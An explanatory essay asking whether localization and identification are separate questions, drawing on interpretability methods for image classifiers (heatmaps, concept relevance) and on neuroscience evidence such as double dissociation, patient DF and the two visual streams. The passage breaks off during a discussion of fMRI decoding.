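# Where and What in Neural Network Interpretability: Are Localization and Identification Separate Questions?

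## The two questions and three ways they could be separate

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that studies how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. It has two large families of methods for networks that classify images. One locates the evidence for a decision in the image, and the other identifies the features the network has learned to recognise. Researchers often call the questions these methods address "where" and "what", terms that neuroscientists had already used for two pathways in the primate brain.

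A photograph of a bird shows the gap between the two questions. In *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2023) computed a heatmap for a picture that a network had labelled "Northern Flicker", a North American woodpecker. The heatmap scores each region of the image by its importance to that label. The highest scores fell on the head, especially the black eye and a red stripe. A reader cannot tell from the heatmap alone whether the colour of the eye and stripe, their shape, or both determined the label, or how much the head mattered compared with the feathers. Heatmaps for other birds helped little, since they nearly always highlighted the head or upper body too.

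An image enters a network as a grid of pixel values and passes through a series of layers, each of which computes new numbers from those in the layer before. In a convolutional network, a common design for image classification, a layer contains many channels. A channel is a feature detector applied at every position of the image, and it might respond to red patches or to a curved edge. Its response at a given position is its activation there, so each channel produces a coarse map of where its feature occurs. The last layer produces one class score per label, and the label with the highest score is the network's prediction. A heatmap, or attribution map, relates one of these scores to regions of the image. A concept is a piece of the network's activity that people have given a readable meaning, such as "fur". It may be one channel, a group of units (the individual artificial neurons), or a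 direction, which is a particular weighted mixture of units.

In neuroscience, the terms "what" and "where" go back to the two-streams hypothesis. In 1982, Leslie Ungerleider and Mortimer Mishkin proposed that visual information leaves the primary visual cortex, at the back of the brain, along two routes. A ventral pathway runs to the temporal lobe and handles object identity, and a dorsal pathway runs to the parietal lobe and handles location. Baker and Kravitz (2024), in *Insights from the Evolving Model of Two Cortical Visual Pathways*, trace the idea to earlier experiments on animals and studies of brain-damaged patients, and credit Ungerleider and Mishkin with tying the difference in function to anatomy. In the 1990s, David Milner and Melvyn Goodale argued that the dorsal pathway serves action rather than location. Strong support came from patient DF, who could post a card through a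 slot whose orientation she could not report. Baker and Kravitz now describe two highly recurrent networks with varied connections, which differ greatly from the two independent pathways in the textbook diagram.

In 2022 and 2023, interpretability researchers used the same words to describe a split in their own field. Local methods explain a single prediction, usually with a heatmap. Global methods show what a network's units respond to in general. Achtibat and colleagues matched "where" to local methods and "what" to global ones, and proposed Concept Relevance Propagation to answer both for one prediction. The CRAFT paper uses the same pair of terms to frame its method. The shared vocabulary can mislead, because the brain hypothesis is about which tissue does which job, while the interpretability papers are about which method answers which question. Two methods can answer different questions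 about a network that has no internal division of labour.

### Two meanings of "where"

Even within interpretability, "where" has two meanings, each with its own "what" question. It can refer to a place in the input, such as the bird's head, or to a place in the network, meaning a layer, a channel or a set of connections on which the output depends.

| | Localization ("where") | Identification ("what") |
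|---|---|---|
| In the input | Which region of the image carries the evidence? | Which feature did the network recognise there? |
| In the network | Which components does the output depend on? | What does each of those components compute? |

The lower row is easy to overlook because a list of important components looks like an explanation. Achtibat and colleagues score every channel in a layer by its importance to a prediction. In one example, channel 274 of a late layer in VGG-16, a standard image classifier, contributes to the label "dog". A high score for that channel is localization in the network, but it doesn't show what the channel does. To identify its function, they collected the pieces of image for which the channel mattered most to the label, and these showed fur. Similarly, a researcher may be able to draw a circuit, a subset of a network's components and connections that reproduces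 a chosen behaviour, and still not know what each part of it computes.

The two-streams hypothesis uses both meanings, since it assigns the processing of places in the visual field to a place in the brain. Neuropsychologists use "localization of function" to mean only the place in the brain. Even that phrase covers two claims, because a region may be necessary for a function without serving only that function. The psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber distinguished the two claims in 1955, as Davies explains in *Double Dissociation* (2010). Teuber asked whether areas other than the temporal lobes are also involved in visual discrimination, and whether the temporal lobes are also involved in other functions.

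### Questions, codes and parts

The claim that "where" and "what" are separate may be about questions, codes or parts, and these three versions differ a good deal in strength.

Two questions are separate when the answer to one does not determine the answer to the other. Suppose a class score is the sum of contributions from a colour channel and a shape channel, and a heatmap shows their total for each region. If a bird's head receives 6 points from colour and 2 from shape in one network, and the reverse in another, both heatmaps show 8 at the head. Achtibat and colleagues give a real example from a network that estimates age from photographs of faces. The heatmaps for three people all highlighted the eye region, but by their analysis the network had picked up different features in each: large irises and round eyes in the person it placed at 3 to 7 years old, more visible eye white and more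 prominent eyebrows in the one it placed at 25 to 32, and heavy wrinkles and tear sacs, along with a large nose, in the one it placed over 60.

Two kinds of information have separate codes when an observer can read one of them from a representation (the activations of some set of units) using the same rule whatever the value of the other. Two questions can be separate even if their answers don't have separate codes. For example, suppose each picture in a set contains either a circle or a square, on either the left or the right. Shape and side are separate questions because neither determines the other. But suppose a unit is active for a circle on the left and a square on the right, and silent for the other two pictures. Someone who knows the side can read the shape from this unit, but the rule that works on the left always gives the wrong answer on the right, so the unit does not code shape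 separately from side.

Separate parts are a stronger matter again: different components handle the two kinds of information, so that damage can remove one and spare the other. Separate codes do not guarantee separate parts, as a slightly different pair of units shows. Write the shape as +1 for a circle and −1 for a square, and the side as +1 for right and −1 for left. Let unit U have the activation shape + side, and unit V the activation shape − side. Then

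(U + V) / 2 = shape, and (U − V) / 2 = side.

The first formula gives the shape on either side and the second gives the side for either shape, so shape and side each have their own code. But U's activation is zero for both a circle on the left and a square on the right, so if V is destroyed, an observer can recover neither the shape nor the side of these pictures. Destroying U has the same effect on the other two pictures. Damaging a single unit therefore cannot remove one kind of information and spare the other.

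Each kind of separation needs different evidence. Comparing heatmaps with concept-based explanations is evidence about whether the questions are separate. Decoding, in which a researcher trains a classifier to predict a property of the stimulus from recorded activity, is evidence about whether the codes are separate. To test whether the parts are separate, the researcher has to damage a component, or interfere with it in some other way, and see what is lost.

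### The logic of dissociation

Decades before anyone deleted a channel from an image classifier, neuropsychologists worked out how to infer from the effects of brain damage that two abilities depend on separate parts. As a hypothetical example, suppose healthy people score at least 90 per cent on two tasks, naming objects and pointing to them, and four patients with brain damage score as follows.

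| Patient | Naming (% correct) | Pointing (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 95 |
| B | 95 | 40 |
| C | 70 | 90 |
| D | 40 | 20 |

Patient A alone shows a single dissociation, in which one task is impaired and another is spared. A may have lost a part of the brain that serves naming and plays no role in pointing, or naming may simply be the harder task. If both tasks draw on one system and naming needs more of it, moderate damage will lower the naming score and leave pointing untouched. Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024), in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, compare this to a person with a damaged knee who walks normally but cannot run properly, even though walking also depends on the knee.

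Patients A and B together form a double dissociation, because A's damage impairs naming and spares pointing, while B's does the reverse. Difficulty no longer explains the pattern. If naming were the harder task for a single system, B, who fails at pointing, ought to fail at naming too. *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* includes a short proof of the general point, credited to Schmidt and Biafora. Let *p* be the amount of the system that still works, and assume that more of it never lowers the score on either task. A points better than B, so A must have the larger *p*. B names better than A, so B must have the larger *p*. Both cannot be true, so a single system that meets this assumption cannot explain both patients.

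The proof depends on comparing patients with each other on each task. C does better than D on both tasks, but their scores also resemble a double dissociation because C is better at pointing than at naming and D is better at naming than at pointing. One system is enough to explain these scores if naming declines steadily with damage while pointing holds up at first and then collapses, and if C's damage is mild and D's severe. Davies takes this warning from the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice. It doesn't apply to a crossover, in which each patient clearly outdoes the other on one of the tasks.

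Two patients with memory disorders show how much the second half of a double dissociation can add. After surgeons removed parts of the medial temporal lobe on both sides of his brain, the patient HM could not commit new events to long-term memory, though he could still repeat six digits forwards and five backwards. This fitted the dominant model of the 1960s, in which information reached long-term memory through short-term memory. On that model, long-term storage needs everything that short-term storage needs and something more, and HM had lost only the additional part. The second patient, KF, had damage to his left parietal lobe from a head injury. When he heard two digits he could recall only the first, yet he learned new material at a normal rate. The model did not allow for this combination, and according to Davies, the balance of support shifted towards models in which information can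 reach long-term memory without passing through the short-term store.

Teuber's 1955 definition of double dissociation required the two patients to have damage in different places. Cognitive neuropsychologists later dropped that condition because they were more interested in the components of the mind than in their location in the brain. Teuber also claimed too much when he said double dissociation was what was needed for "conclusive proof" of specific function.

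### Double dissociation without modules

The best-known counterexample is an artificial network in Plaut's *Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (1995) that pronounces words by way of their meanings. Activity passes from letter units through a layer of hidden units to units that stand for features of meaning, and a loop of "clean-up" units then refines the result until it settles on a word's meaning. Removing 20 per cent of the connections from the letter units to the hidden units made the network very poor at abstract words, though it did relatively well on concrete ones. Removing 70 per cent of the connections from the meaning units to the clean-up units made it worse at concrete words than at abstract ones. Brain-damaged patients show the same two opposite patterns. Bullinaria's *Connectionist Neuropsychology* (2005) cites the patient CAV, who read 55 per cent of abstract words and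 36 per cent of concrete ones, and the patient PW, who read 13 per cent of abstract words and 67 per cent of concrete ones. On the traditional reasoning, this crossover would point to separate modules for abstract and concrete words.

Plaut's network has no separate modules for abstract and concrete words. Every connection helps read both. The forward connections make a first approximation to the meaning, and the clean-up loop corrects it. Concrete words have more features of meaning, and these tend to occur together, so the loop does more for them. Abstract words have fewer features and depend more on the first approximation. Bullinaria accepts all this and objects mainly to the word "modularity". He points out that the two sites of damage do contribute differently to the two kinds of word, and that whether they count as modules depends on a definition that varies between authors and often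 goes unstated. He would rather everyone stopped using the term. In terms of localization and identification, the damage correctly located two sets of connections that do different work, but anyone who then identified that work as "reads abstract words" and "reads concrete words" would have been wrong.

Malharin and colleagues repeated the exercise on a simpler network, with letter units connected directly to meaning units and no hidden layer. They trained ten versions on 80 words, made ten copies of each, and deleted between 10 and 80 per cent of the connections at random. Damage to the connections from letters to meanings usually hurt abstract words more, but at every level of damage some copies did worse on concrete words, so damage to the same set of connections could produce either deficit. Damage among the meaning units produced almost exclusively concrete deficits. However, their test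 was lenient. They counted a copy as having a deficit in one category if its output was further from the target for that category than for the other, even when both had deteriorated. Patients C and D would also pass this test.

Chance alone can also produce the pattern. Juola and Plunkett, in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* (2000), obtained apparent double dissociations from a network with a single route and a single mechanism. They explained them as the two tails of a bell curve, since damaging a network in enough random ways will produce a few lopsided results in each direction. Davies gives figures from a later study by Plunkett and Bandelow, who trained one network to form plurals and past tenses, then lesioned it 13,720 separate times, each time removing a random one per cent of its connections. By a strict criterion, 126 of the damaged networks kept regular verbs and lost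 irregular ones, while one did the reverse. Double dissociations are therefore very rare in a single-route network, and Davies puts the probability at about 1.3 in a million. Bullinaria found that in small networks an individual unit can do so much of the processing that it acts as a module, and that many apparent double dissociations become single ones as the network grows. He could still get a crossover from a large network with no modules, but only by balancing the frequency of the training items against their regularity and comparing two types of damage.

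Some counterexamples need no simulation. Chater, in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?* (2003), imagines one person who is allergic to prawns but can eat peanuts, and another with the opposite allergy. This would not justify inferring separate digestive systems for prawns and peanuts, since the two foods share nearly all of the machinery and differ in some small late step. Shallice gives an example closer to the present subject, in which one patient may be blind at 9 degrees from the centre of gaze but see well at 15, while another has the reverse loss. The damage shows that different patches of visual cortex serve different places in the visual field, but the patches are regions of one continuous map, with the same kind of processing throughout.

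Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, argued that a single process can produce both single and double dissociations, and proposed a stricter test that they called reversed association. It requires one pair of conditions in which the scores on both tasks rise or fall together, and another pair in which one score rises while the other falls. They returned to the problem in *What can we infer from double dissociations?* (2003), and Kadlec and van Rooij spelled out the assumptions in a reply, *Beyond Existence*. If both scores depend on the same process, and each always moves in one direction as that process improves, a reversed association is impossible, so observing one rules out a single process. If both scores are also known to move in the same direction, a plain crossover like that of A and B is enough to rule it out.

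This still does not establish two independent processes. Kadlec and van Rooij give a case in which a process at level *p* wholly determines a second process, whose level is −*p*². If the score on one task is the sum of the two levels, *p* − *p*², it rises until *p* reaches 0.5 and then falls. If the score on another task always rises with *p*, the two scores move together up to that point and in opposite directions after it. This is a reversed association, even though the two processes cannot vary independently.

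Davies concludes that the inference from double dissociation was never a deduction, and that it works as evidence does elsewhere in science, by shifting the odds between rival explanations. In the notation of probability,

P(two routes | data) / P(one route | data) = [P(data | two routes) / P(data | one route)] × [P(two routes) / P(one route)].

The bracket in the middle measures how much the double dissociation should change anyone's opinion. It is hard to estimate from two patients whose injuries cannot be repeated. It is easier to estimate in an artificial network, because a researcher can choose where to damage the network, repeat the damage thousands of times and count how often each pattern appears, as Plunkett and Bandelow did. Davies argues that the same scores in a double dissociation can be stronger evidence for separate mechanisms when the locations of the lesions are known and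 different, which restores some of the value of Teuber's original condition.

Suppose researchers find a crossover in a brain or a network, where damage at one known site mainly impairs identifying an object and damage at another mainly impairs locating it. They can reject the idea that both abilities draw on one resource and differ only in difficulty, but they can't yet say that one site is for identity and the other for location. Two sites that each serve both abilities unequally would produce the same scores.

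## Evidence from brain damage and behaviour

The two-streams hypothesis grew out of experiments in which researchers damaged part of an animal's brain and recorded what the animal could no longer do. In the 1960s, Schneider found that hamsters with damage to the superior colliculus, a structure in the midbrain, oriented poorly towards objects but could still tell patterns apart. Damage to the visual cortex had the opposite effect. In *One brain*, an article for the British Psychological Society, Goodale and Milner credit Ungerleider and Mishkin with keeping this distinction between "localisation and identification" but moving it entirely into the cerebral cortex. *The “What” and “How” of Pantomime Actions* (MacNeil and Enns, 2024) reports that Mishkin was still considering a midbrain route for spatial vision in 1972, and dropped the idea when monkeys with damaged or missing superior colliculi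 judged spatial relations normally.

### Lesions in monkeys

Pohl published the central comparison in 1973. In the landmark task, a monkey chose between two covered food wells, and the food was in the well nearer to an object. In the object discrimination task, the monkey had to choose whichever of two different-looking objects brought a reward. Parietal lesions impaired the landmark task but not object discrimination, and temporal lesions did the reverse. Ungerleider and Haxby (1994) describe the same contrast over a wider range of tests. Monkeys with lesions of the inferior temporal cortex did badly at discriminating patterns, objects and colours, but could still reach accurately and judge which of two identical objects was closer to a landmark. Monkeys with posterior parietal lesions had the opposite problem.

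MacNeil and Enns summarise another study, in which monkeys had lesions of varying extent in three parts of the posterior parietal cortex. Only the monkeys' judgements of distance suffered, and those that had lost more tissue did worse.

The crossover between the effects of parietal and temporal lesions rules out a difference in task difficulty as the explanation. But the tasks differ in more than the kind of information they require. In object discrimination the monkey reaches for the object it has to look at, whereas in the landmark task it looks at one object and reaches for another. Earlier experiments had found that parietal lesions could impair discrimination when the cue and the food were in different places. Separating the two may just add another spatial demand, but it may also make guiding the hand more demanding.

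To establish that these were pathways, Mishkin and Ungerleider also had to show that the parietal and temporal areas depended on signals from the primary visual cortex, or striate cortex. They used crossed lesions. Suppose a surgeon removes the left parietal cortex and the right striate cortex. The right parietal cortex still works, but it can now receive signals from striate cortex only from the left hemisphere, through the corpus callosum, the thick bundle of fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. When the surgeon then cuts the corpus callosum, the monkey still has one working striate cortex and one working parietal cortex, but no route between them.

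Baker and Kravitz explain that the last step, the callosal cut, was needed because poor performance after the first two lesions showed only that both regions contributed to the task, not that one supplied the other. A further deficit after the cut was evidence that the connection itself mattered. The experimenters applied the same method to the temporal cortex. *Functional localization within the prefrontal cortex* points out, for a different pair of areas, that crossed lesions also avoid the general disruption of behaviour that can follow when an animal loses an area on both sides.

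By removing different portions of the striate cortex, the experimenters also found that the ventral pathway relied on central vision, while the dorsal pathway relied equally on central and peripheral vision. More recent lesion studies cast doubt on the idea that each pathway is a simple chain of stages. Area TEO is often drawn as the stage before area TE in the temporal cortex, yet Baker and Kravitz cite work in which removing TE impaired recognition and removing TEO did not. When the task was sorting images into categories, removing both areas caused a deficit roughly equal to the sum of the deficits from removing each one alone, which suggests that they work partly in parallel.

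### What patient DF can and cannot do

DF, the patient in the card-and-slot experiment, was 34 when carbon monoxide from a badly vented water heater left her in a coma in 1988. *The Two Visual Systems Hypothesis* (Whitwell, Milner and Goodale, 2014) reports that when she woke, she could not recognise common objects by sight, or even her husband and friends. She improved somewhat but never regained the ability to identify objects by their shape, a condition called visual form agnosia. Her perception of colour and texture remained relatively intact. By 2014, more than 45 published studies had compared what she could perceive with what she could do.

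Many of those studies use a set of flat blocks named after the psychologist Robert Efron. In one version the blocks range from 10 by 2.5 centimetres to a 5-centimetre square. They have about the same surface area and match in colour, texture and weight, so they differ only in their proportions. DF cannot tell the square from the oblongs. If an experimenter asks her to show the width of a block by opening her finger and thumb, the gap is unrelated to its width. But when she reaches to pick up a block, her hand opens wider for a wide block than for a narrow one, well before she touches it.

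Researchers measure this grip scaling by tracking markers on the thumb and index finger. During a normal reach the hand opens wider than the object, is at its widest about three quarters of the way there, and then closes. The researchers plot the widest opening against the width of the block and fit a straight line:

peak opening = *a* + *b* × width.

The slope *b* is the grip scaling. With a slope of 0.8, a block 10 millimetres wider makes the hand open 8 millimetres further. With a slope of zero, the hand opens by the same amount for every block. The same slope can be calculated for the gap DF makes when she is only showing the width. Across the studies that Whitwell and colleagues compared, her slopes were essentially zero for showing the width and clearly positive for grasping.

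The slot experiment gave a similar result for orientation. According to *How do the two visual streams interact with each other?* (Milner, 2017), DF failed even when she only had to match the slot's angle with a hand-held card while keeping her arm still. When she posted the card, video showed her hand turning the right way from the start of the movement, so a wrist problem did not explain the failure. In a third task, she picked up flat, pebble-like objects with irregular outlines. She placed her finger and thumb at points that gave a stable hold, though she could not say whether two of them had the same shape.

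DF's ability to guide her hand by sight is also limited. When she had to post a T-shaped object into a T-shaped opening, she succeeded on about half the trials and was almost always wrong by about 90 degrees on the others. Milner infers that she can align her hand with one main edge but cannot combine two orientations into a shape. She also fails to scale her grip to a block if the experimenter removes it and she has to show, two seconds later, how she would have picked it up. Healthy people can do this after 30 seconds. Poor memory does not explain the failure, because DF opens her hand wider for an imaginary orange than for an imaginary strawberry, and with her eyes closed she can show a width of 5 centimetres as accurately as anyone. Goodale, Milner and their colleagues argue that a delayed grasp depends on a stored percept of the block, and that DF never had one.

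### Optic ataxia and the other half of the dissociation

DF's case alone is a single dissociation, and it may arise because grasping a block is easier than judging it. The complementary evidence comes from patients with optic ataxia, a difficulty in using vision to guide movement that follows damage to the posterior parietal cortex. One such patient, R.V., who had damage on both sides, could readily tell the pebble-like objects apart but put finger and thumb in the wrong places, so the objects often slipped. DF could grasp the same objects but could not tell them apart.

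To narrow down the site of the damage, Karnath and Perenin compared 16 patients who had optic ataxia after damage on one side of the brain with patients who had parietal damage but no optic ataxia. The damage specific to the first group overlapped most in the parieto-occipital cortex, where the parietal and occipital lobes meet, and in the neighbouring precuneus. All 16 misreached for targets in the outer part of the visual field on the side opposite the lesion. Errors in central vision also occur in optic ataxia but are less common. This matters for the comparison with DF because most of her successes are with objects straight in front of her.

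### From "where" to "how"

Under the original hypothesis, someone with a damaged "what" pathway and a working "where" pathway should be able to locate a block but not use its shape. DF does use shape, along with width and orientation, to guide her hand. Goodale and Milner therefore reassigned the dorsal stream from location to action in 1992, leaving perception to the ventral stream, and people began to speak of "what" and "how". They had already written in 1991, with two colleagues, that the division lay in "the different uses to which vision can be put" and not in different subsets of visual information.

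DF's performance with locations also supports this. Milner reports that DF reaches accurately for single items spread across her visual field, despite a severe deficit in perceiving how the items are arranged. Her abilities divide roughly as follows.

| Information | Reporting it | Acting on it at once |
|---|---|---|
| Width, orientation, simple shape | Fails | Largely succeeds |
| Location | Poor at relations between items | Succeeds if free to look at the target |

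The columns differ much more than the rows. A division by kind of information would have produced the opposite.

The revision fits some of the monkey results better than others. Ungerleider and Haxby counted visually guided reaching as a spatial task, but it could equally be called an action. The landmark task is harder to reclassify because the monkey must judge which well is closer to an object. Milner argues that combining several locations in this way requires the ventral stream, yet parietal damage impaired monkeys on the task. Perhaps the monkeys had difficulty directing the hand away from the landmark, or perhaps parietal cortex contributes to spatial judgement as well as to action. DF's brain damage is too widespread to decide between these explanations.

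The two uses of vision also don't rely on fully separate pathways. Evidence from healthy people comes from transcranial magnetic stimulation, in which a magnetic pulse briefly disrupts a patch of cortex. In an experiment Milner describes, Cohen and colleagues found that pulses over a dorsal grasping area disrupted both immediate and delayed grasps, whereas pulses over the ventral shape area disrupted only delayed ones. A delayed grasp therefore seems to draw on both streams. A philosophical critique, *A fresh look at the two visual streams*, likewise holds that the streams no longer look like isolated processing systems.

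### The damage in DF's dorsal stream

DF's value as evidence depends on which brain areas her accident damaged. Brain scans show that she has lost the lateral occipital cortex on both sides, a ventral area that responds to the shapes of objects in healthy people. No such response is detectable in DF. But the first clinical scans also showed damage to the left parieto-occipital cortex. Later scans confirmed this damage and found shrinkage in nearby dorsal areas of both hemispheres. The most recent scans in Whitwell and colleagues' review show lesions in the parieto-occipital cortex on both sides.

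Hesse, Ball and Schenk (2014), in *Pointing in Visual Periphery*, tested whether this damage had consequences. DF and nine women of about her age pointed at dots that appeared at 12 positions on a touch screen, up to 18.4 degrees from the centre, and disappeared when the pointing finger lifted off. When DF could move her eyes freely, she was as accurate as the other women except when pointing with her right hand to the farthest targets on the right, where she has lost part of her visual field. When she had to keep her eyes on a central cross, she made large errors with both hands and on both sides, a pattern typical of damage to both parietal lobes. Hesse and colleagues conclude that DF has both ventral and dorsal damage, so an intact dorsal stream cannot explain what she does well. Rossit, Harvey and colleagues, in *Impaired peripheral reaching and on-line corrections in patient DF*, describe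 her as having both optic ataxia and visual form agnosia.

Whitwell and colleagues accept the damage and most of its consequences, but they reply that different parts of the dorsal stream do different jobs. The parieto-occipital cortex helps guide reaches into the periphery, and it shows little or no activity when DF reaches. The anterior intraparietal sulcus, farther forward, has long been associated with grasping, and it is strongly active when she grasps. They also cite a patient, MH, with parieto-occipital damage on one side. His grip scaling was poor when he had to reach for objects in the affected part of his visual field, but normal when the objects were close enough to pick up without reaching.

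The reply is convincing about grasping, but it credits DF's skill to a spared area within a damaged stream, so her case is no longer evidence about the stream as a whole. It also means that reaching does not distinguish her from the patients with optic ataxia, since both have trouble reaching in peripheral vision. The contrast depends on grasping in central vision, where the comparison with R.V. still holds.

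Researchers also doubted whether DF's actions were as good as the early reports suggested. In *20 years later*, Himmelbach, Boehme and Karnath (2012) compared her original results on the slot, the Efron blocks and the pebble-like shapes with those of 20 new age-matched controls. Her grip scaling for the blocks fell within their range, but her card posting was slightly but significantly worse, and she chose worse grasp points on the pebble-like shapes. She therefore met the criterion only for a "strong" dissociation, in which both abilities may be impaired but one is dramatically worse, and not for a "classic" one, in which one ability is impaired and the other is normal.

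When Whitwell and colleagues pooled several studies, they found that DF had a deficit even in grasping the blocks, with shallower slopes than the controls. The difference between her grasping and her width estimates was still far outside the controls' range. This strong dissociation shows that her grasp uses information missing from her reports, but it doesn't show that the ventral stream contributes nothing to a normal grasp. Her small deficits could mean that it does contribute, or they could come from her dorsal damage.

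### Touch and pantomime

Schenk proposed that DF grasped accurately partly because she could feel where her finger and thumb ended up on the block and use this on later trials to compensate for her poor vision. In his experiment, she reached for a block she saw in a mirror, but there was no block where it appeared to be, so her fingers closed on air. Her grip no longer scaled with the block's size at all. Without touch, he argued, her degraded vision of form would not be enough to guide her grip. If he is right, the grasping results do not show that she has a healthy visual route to action.

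Goodale, Milner and Whitwell answered that grasping an object that isn't there is a pantomime. People who know that their fingers will meet nothing pretend to grasp what they see, and this requires the conscious perception DF lacks. This answer could easily become circular if every task DF fails is labelled a pantomime afterwards, so it needs evidence from other people. *Real-time vision, tactile cues, and visual form agnosia* (Whitwell, Ganel and colleagues, 2015) provides some. Healthy people reached to grasp blocks they saw in a mirror, with or without a real block behind it. Removing the block made them start later, move more slowly and open their hands less, and it made their slopes steeper. The same changes appeared when they openly pretended to grasp a copy of a visible block.

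The paper also returned to an older experiment in which DF looked at a block and reached for an imaginary copy 7.5 centimetres to one side. The blocks were only a centimetre high, so her fingers touched the table at the end of the movement. Her grip scaling in this task was normal compared with that of eight new control participants. Touching the table could signal that she had finished the reach, but it gave her no information about the block's width. In other experiments, the object she grasped stayed at one intermediate width while the width she saw changed from trial to trial, and her grip varied with the width she saw. Touch therefore cannot be the source of her information about size. Some contact at the end of the movement does seem necessary for the grasping system to work normally, and Schenk's experiment still supports that narrower point.

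The pantomime account also has unresolved problems. Whitwell and colleagues found steeper slopes without touch, but MacNeil and Enns report that pantomimed grasps usually match the object's size less closely than real ones, and sometimes not at all. A steep slope is therefore not a reliable sign of pantomime. MacNeil and Enns also describe a growing view that both streams contribute to pantomime. If so, DF would still lack the ventral contribution, so the reply to Schenk would still hold, but her failure at pantomime would no longer isolate what the ventral stream does.

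### Cooling the auditory cortex

Hearing offers a cleaner test of the original "what" and "where" distinction, because an experimenter can switch a region off and on again in the same animal. Dolgin's *Brain-freeze reveals auditory pathways* describes a 2008 experiment in which Lomber and Malhotra placed cooling coils on the surface of the auditory cortex in three cats. When they cooled the posterior auditory field, the cats could not locate a sound but could still tell sound patterns apart. Cooling the anterior auditory field had the opposite effect. Each cat served as its own comparison, so the experimenters did not have to match two patients with different injuries. David Moore, a hearing researcher who did not take part, accepted that the experiment had separated the two tasks but doubted that all "what" and "where" hearing would divide between the same regions.

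In *Evidence for distinct human auditory cortex regions for sound location versus identity*, Ahveninen, Huang and colleagues (2013) report a similar but milder effect in people. They applied magnetic pulses while volunteers compared pairs of sounds. Pulses to posterior regions delayed judgements of location more than judgements of identity, and pulses to anterior regions did the reverse. The volunteers became slower but did not lose either ability, so both regions may contribute to both tasks, but unequally.

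Town, Poole and colleagues (2023), in *Reversible inactivation of ferret auditory cortex impairs spatial and non-spatial hearing*, found a region that serves both locating and identifying sounds. They cooled a large part of the primary auditory cortex in two ferrets. The animals got worse at reporting which of several loudspeakers had produced a burst of noise. They also got worse at telling two vowels apart when noise came from the same place as the vowel. They could still tell the vowels apart without noise, or with the noise on the opposite side, so cooling had not simply made them deaf or unwilling to work.

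The cat and ferret results are compatible if sound passes through shared tissue before the brain processes its location and identity separately. Town and colleagues expect that cooling areas beyond the primary cortex might disrupt one task and not the other. But the ferrets' cooling loops covered part of the anterior auditory field as well as the primary area next to it, so the experiment cannot show which of the two areas each task needed. Whether an experimenter finds a division between location and identity therefore depends on where the loop is placed and how much tissue it covers.

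### Illusions in healthy people

Experiments with visual illusions look for the split between perception and action in people without brain damage. In a size-contrast illusion, the same disc looks larger when surrounded by small discs than by large ones. If a person reaching for it opens their hand by the same amount in both cases, the grasp must be guided by an estimate of size that the illusion has not distorted. Many experiments have found that illusions affect actions less than judgements, but the effect varies. Hesse and colleagues mention findings that the illusion influences grasps with the left hand but has little effect on grasps with the right, even in left-handed people.

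Critics have disputed both whether these experiments are sound and what would follow if they were. Henke (2024) addresses both disputes in *Reexamining the Psychophysical Evidence for the Two Visual Streams* and concludes that the evidence strongly supports distinct representations for perception and action, but only moderately supports distinct systems that generate them. A person may have two estimates of the same disc, one distorted and one not, but a single system could produce both. It could, for instance, pass an early estimate to the hand and adjust a later one to the surroundings before it reaches awareness.

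Henke's two representations are both estimates of size, made for different uses, so they are not separate codes for "what" and "where". Lesions and cooling cannot establish separate codes either, because they remove a signal without revealing how the tissue carried it. The crossovers in monkeys and cats do support a division into separate parts, at least at the sites and on the tasks the experimenters chose. DF's case also supports a division, but between reporting and acting, and information about shape is available for both.

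## Evidence from brain imaging and anatomy

Brain imaging lets researchers look for the two pathways in healthy people. Haxby, Grady and colleagues (1991), in *Dissociation of object and spatial visual processing pathways in human extrastriate cortex*, used positron emission tomography (PET), which uses a radioactive tracer to measure blood flow in the brain. Blood flow increases where tissue is more active. Healthy young men matched faces, matched the locations of dots, or did a control task. Both matching tasks raised blood flow in the lateral occipital cortex. Only face matching raised it in a region farther forward and lower down, towards the temporal lobe, and only location matching raised it in the parietal lobe.

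The lesion experiments on monkeys had pointed to the same parts of the brain. But faces and dots look different, so some of the contrast may come from the pictures rather than the task. *Specialization and integration of brain responses to object recognition and location detection* (Pennick and Kana, 2012) used photographs of household objects for both tasks. Its 22 volunteers either recognised the object or reported its position during functional MRI (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen. Locating objects produced more activity in the dorsal stream, and recognising them produced more in occipital, left inferior temporal and left inferior frontal areas. The dorsal and ventral areas also worked together more closely during location than during recognition.

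### What predicts dorsal and ventral involvement

Borst, Thompson and Kosslyn (2011), in *Understanding the Dorsal and Ventral Systems of the Human Cerebral Cortex*, asked how well "what" and "where" predict such results across the literature. They collected 107 experiments from 77 studies. Most used fMRI, and about a third studied brain lesions. For each experiment they recorded what the task required and whether it involved dorsal cortex, ventral cortex or both. They counted an area as involved if it became active or if damage to it caused a deficit. They then fitted a logistic regression, which models the odds of involvement, *p*/(1 − *p*), as a product of factors, one for each feature of the task. A factor of 5, for example, raises a probability of 50 per cent to about 83 per cent.

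Borst and colleagues entered the traditional "what" and "where" variables into the regression first, then added any others that improved the prediction. The regression coefficients convert to the following factors.

| Feature of the task | Odds of dorsal involvement | Odds of ventral involvement |
|---|---|---|
| "Where": spatial relations in a visual task | × 5.1 | × 0.28 |
| "What": shape, colour or texture in a visual task | × 0.12 | × 3.6 |
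| Processing a sequence | × 20 | × 0.13 |
| Movement | × 8.7 | not selected |
| Classification | not selected | × 4.6 |

Borst and colleagues conclude that the old dichotomy is too simple. In their account, the dorsal system generates expectations and checks them against what happens over time, while the ventral system classifies. The table supports a weaker conclusion, because "what" and "where" still predict involvement in the expected directions when the other variables are in the model. Borst and colleagues also counted much of the upper frontal lobe as dorsal. When they analysed the front and back of this dorsal region separately, sequences were associated with the front, and spatial relations and movement were associated with the back, where Ungerleider and Mishkin had placed their pathway.

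The analysis is a poor test of the rival distinction between "what" and "how". The coefficient for "how" was 17.66 with a p-value of 1.00. A coefficient that large with a p-value that high typically occurs when nearly every task of that type has the same outcome, so the regression can't estimate an effect.

### From average activity to decoding

A region that is more active during face matching than during location matching may still carry information about location, partly because the comparison removes activity common to both tasks. People matching faces also see each face at some location, and a region that registers location automatically will do so in both tasks.

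The other reason is that averaging can hide a pattern. An fMRI image consists of voxels, small blocks of tissue that each contain many neurons. Suppose one voxel responds at level 6 to an object on the left and 4 to an object on the right, and its neighbour does the reverse. The average is 5 in both cases, so it doesn't reveal the object's location. A researcher can still tell which side the object is on by checking which voxel is more active.

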